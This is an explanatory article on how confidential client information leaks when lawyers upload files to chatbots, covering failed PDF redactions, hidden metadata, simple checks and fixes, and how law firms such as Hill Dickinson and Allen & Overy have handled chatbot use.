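Lawyers often upload whole files, and a file can contain much more than its pages show. A PDF stores text as characters with positions, so if someone draws a black rectangle over a name, the name stays in the file. A chatbot that extracts the text before passing it to the model will usually pick up the name.

In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document whose blacked-out text could still be copied. Reporters pasted the hidden passages elsewhere and read that prosecutors believed Manafort had shared polling data with an associate linked to Russian intelligence.

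The same problem is less obvious in scanned documents. Scanning software often adds an invisible layer of recognised text to make the page searchable, and blacking out the image does not remove that text. Word files can contain tracked changes, comments and the author's name, spreadsheets can contain hidden rows, and a cropped picture may still include the area that was cropped out. A file name can also reveal the parties to a deal, as in "Corvane offer for Hestle v7".

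Anyone can check a file in a few minutes:

1. Search it for a name that should be gone, and for part of the name.
2. Select all the text, paste it into a plain text editor and read what appears where the boxes were. A text extraction program does the same for many files at once.
3. Open the document's properties and look at the title, author and company.
4. For Word and Excel files, run the built-in Document Inspector, which lists comments, tracked changes and hidden content.

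One way to fix a PDF is to use a redaction tool that deletes the text under the mark, then remove the hidden data and repeat the check. Another is to turn the redacted pages into images and run text recognition on them, so that the new text layer contains only what is visible. For a prompt, the simplest method is to paste in the few paragraphs the question needs instead of uploading the file.

In *Story Beyond the Eye* (2022), Bland, Iyer and Levchenko showed that even after a name is correctly deleted, the exact spacing of the remaining characters in some PDFs reveals its width precisely enough to shorten a list of candidates. Replacing all values with labels of one fixed length avoids this.

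People also forget to redact later mentions of the same information. The public file of the publishers' sanctions motion against OpenAI has many redactions, and the text underneath has been removed, so nobody can copy it. One redaction hides how many of the 20 million selected logs OpenAI allowed to be deleted. About three pages later, the motion states without redaction that OpenAI replaced "over a million conversations (5%)" because of its deletions, which is very probably the hidden figure. Removing every later mention of a value, as pii-roundtrip does, works only if the value appears in the same form each time, so someone still has to read the document for sentences that give the same information in other words.

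### What law firms have done

In February 2025 BBC News reported on an internal email at Hill Dickinson, an international law firm with more than a thousand staff. The firm had recorded over 32,000 hits on ChatGPT in one week, more than 3,000 on DeepSeek and almost 50,000 on the writing assistant Grammarly, and much of this use did not follow its AI policy. It then limited access to such tools to staff who requested it, and soon approved some requests. The hits show the demand that a restriction has to deal with, but a hit is not a prompt, and the count doesn't show how many prompts included client information.

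Allen & Overy took the opposite approach and gave its lawyers a contracted tool. In February 2023 it announced that it was adopting Harvey, a legal assistant built on OpenAI's models, after a trial in which 3,500 lawyers had asked about 40,000 questions, or only about 11 each. The announcement included no figures for how many lawyers went on using public chatbots.

A firm choosing between these approaches could reduce the uncertainty by counting visits to public chatbots from its network before it introduces a contracted tool and again three months later. It can also ask a sample of lawyers, in confidence, what they type into chatbots on their phones. It should check whether its agreement obliges the provider to tell the firm when someone demands its prompts in a lawsuit. Without that notice, the firm may not learn of a demand in time to claim privilege for its client.
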